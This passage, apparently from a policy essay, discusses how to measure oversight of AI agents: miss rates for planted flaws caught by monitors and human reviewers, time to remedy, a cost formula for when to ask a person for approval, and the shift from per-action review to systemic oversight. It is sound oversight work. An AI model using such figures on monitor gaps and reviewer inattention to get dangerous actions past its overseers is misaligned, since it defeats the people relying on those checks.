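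The miss rate also depends on what counts as catching a flaw. Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting the share of planted flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers identify. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws. Monitors flag 900, an automated filter passes 450 of those to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 360. The proposed miss rate is 10%, because neither the monitors nor the reviewers identified the other 100 flaws. If a flaw counts as caught only when a person recognises it, the miss rate is 64%. Since people at Anthropic read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that monitors flag, a company should report both figures.

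Pistillo and colleagues would also measure how long it takes to fix a problem, adding the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to the remedy. In the September incident at OpenAI, the first two steps took 18 minutes and the last took two and a half hours. That response would have scored very well on a test that checked only whether someone noticed the problem.

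One proposed test for decisions reserved for people is to plant flawed proposals and count how many the decision-makers reject. This is a good idea, but such decisions are rare. If a company's leaders saw 20 planted proposals in a year and rejected every one, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. It would also be hard to disguise a fake proposal to release a model from them. The test might work better on the staff who prepare the evidence for those decisions, because they handle many more cases.

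### When to ask a person at all

Every approval step delays the work, and the delay costs more as agents get faster. Asking a person is worthwhile on average if

p × h × L > D

where p is the chance that an action is dangerous, h is the chance that she stops a dangerous one, L is the harm it would do, and D is the cost of the delay and her time.

Suppose asking for approval costs $20 and one action in 1,000 is dangerous. The table shows how much harm a dangerous action would have to do for asking to be worth the cost. The hurried reviewer's rates and the automated check's 89% come from Anthropic's trial of 1,053 testers, but the attentive reviewer's 80% is invented.

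| Reviewer | Share of dangerous actions she stops | Harm at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried, with no automated check | 14% | About $140,000 |
| Attentive, with no automated check | 80% | $25,000 |
| Hurried, after an automated check | 5% of those that get through | About $3.6 million |
| Attentive, after an automated check | 80% of those that get through | About $230,000 |

A good automated check therefore removes most of the reason to ask even an attentive person about routine actions. There is still a strong case for asking about the few actions that could do enormous damage, and about those whose chance of being dangerous is well above one in 1,000.

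Whether a person has to judge an agent's work also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues note that a program can check a mathematical proof or formally verify code, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. But the person who wants a logo has to judge whether it is compelling, because that is a matter of preference. Automated checks are also less likely to catch mistakes that the checker shares with the agent, so a company that relies on them needs people to plant flaws, study what the checker missed and correct the checker. This would be what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, and it would not require people to keep up with each of the agent's actions.

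Green's argument suggests that it is a mistake for a company to keep a human approval step when tests show that it adds almost nothing. The approver would take the blame for decisions she did not really make, and everyone else would assume that someone was checking. A company may be tempted to keep the step because it looks responsible and costs little, but it would be more honest to remove it and hold the company responsible for the automated check.

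Sometimes neither people nor automated checks will catch enough errors. The EDPS advises that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, it should not be used until its makers have fixed the underlying problem. Green reached much the same conclusion about algorithms that governments did not trust to work without people overruling them.
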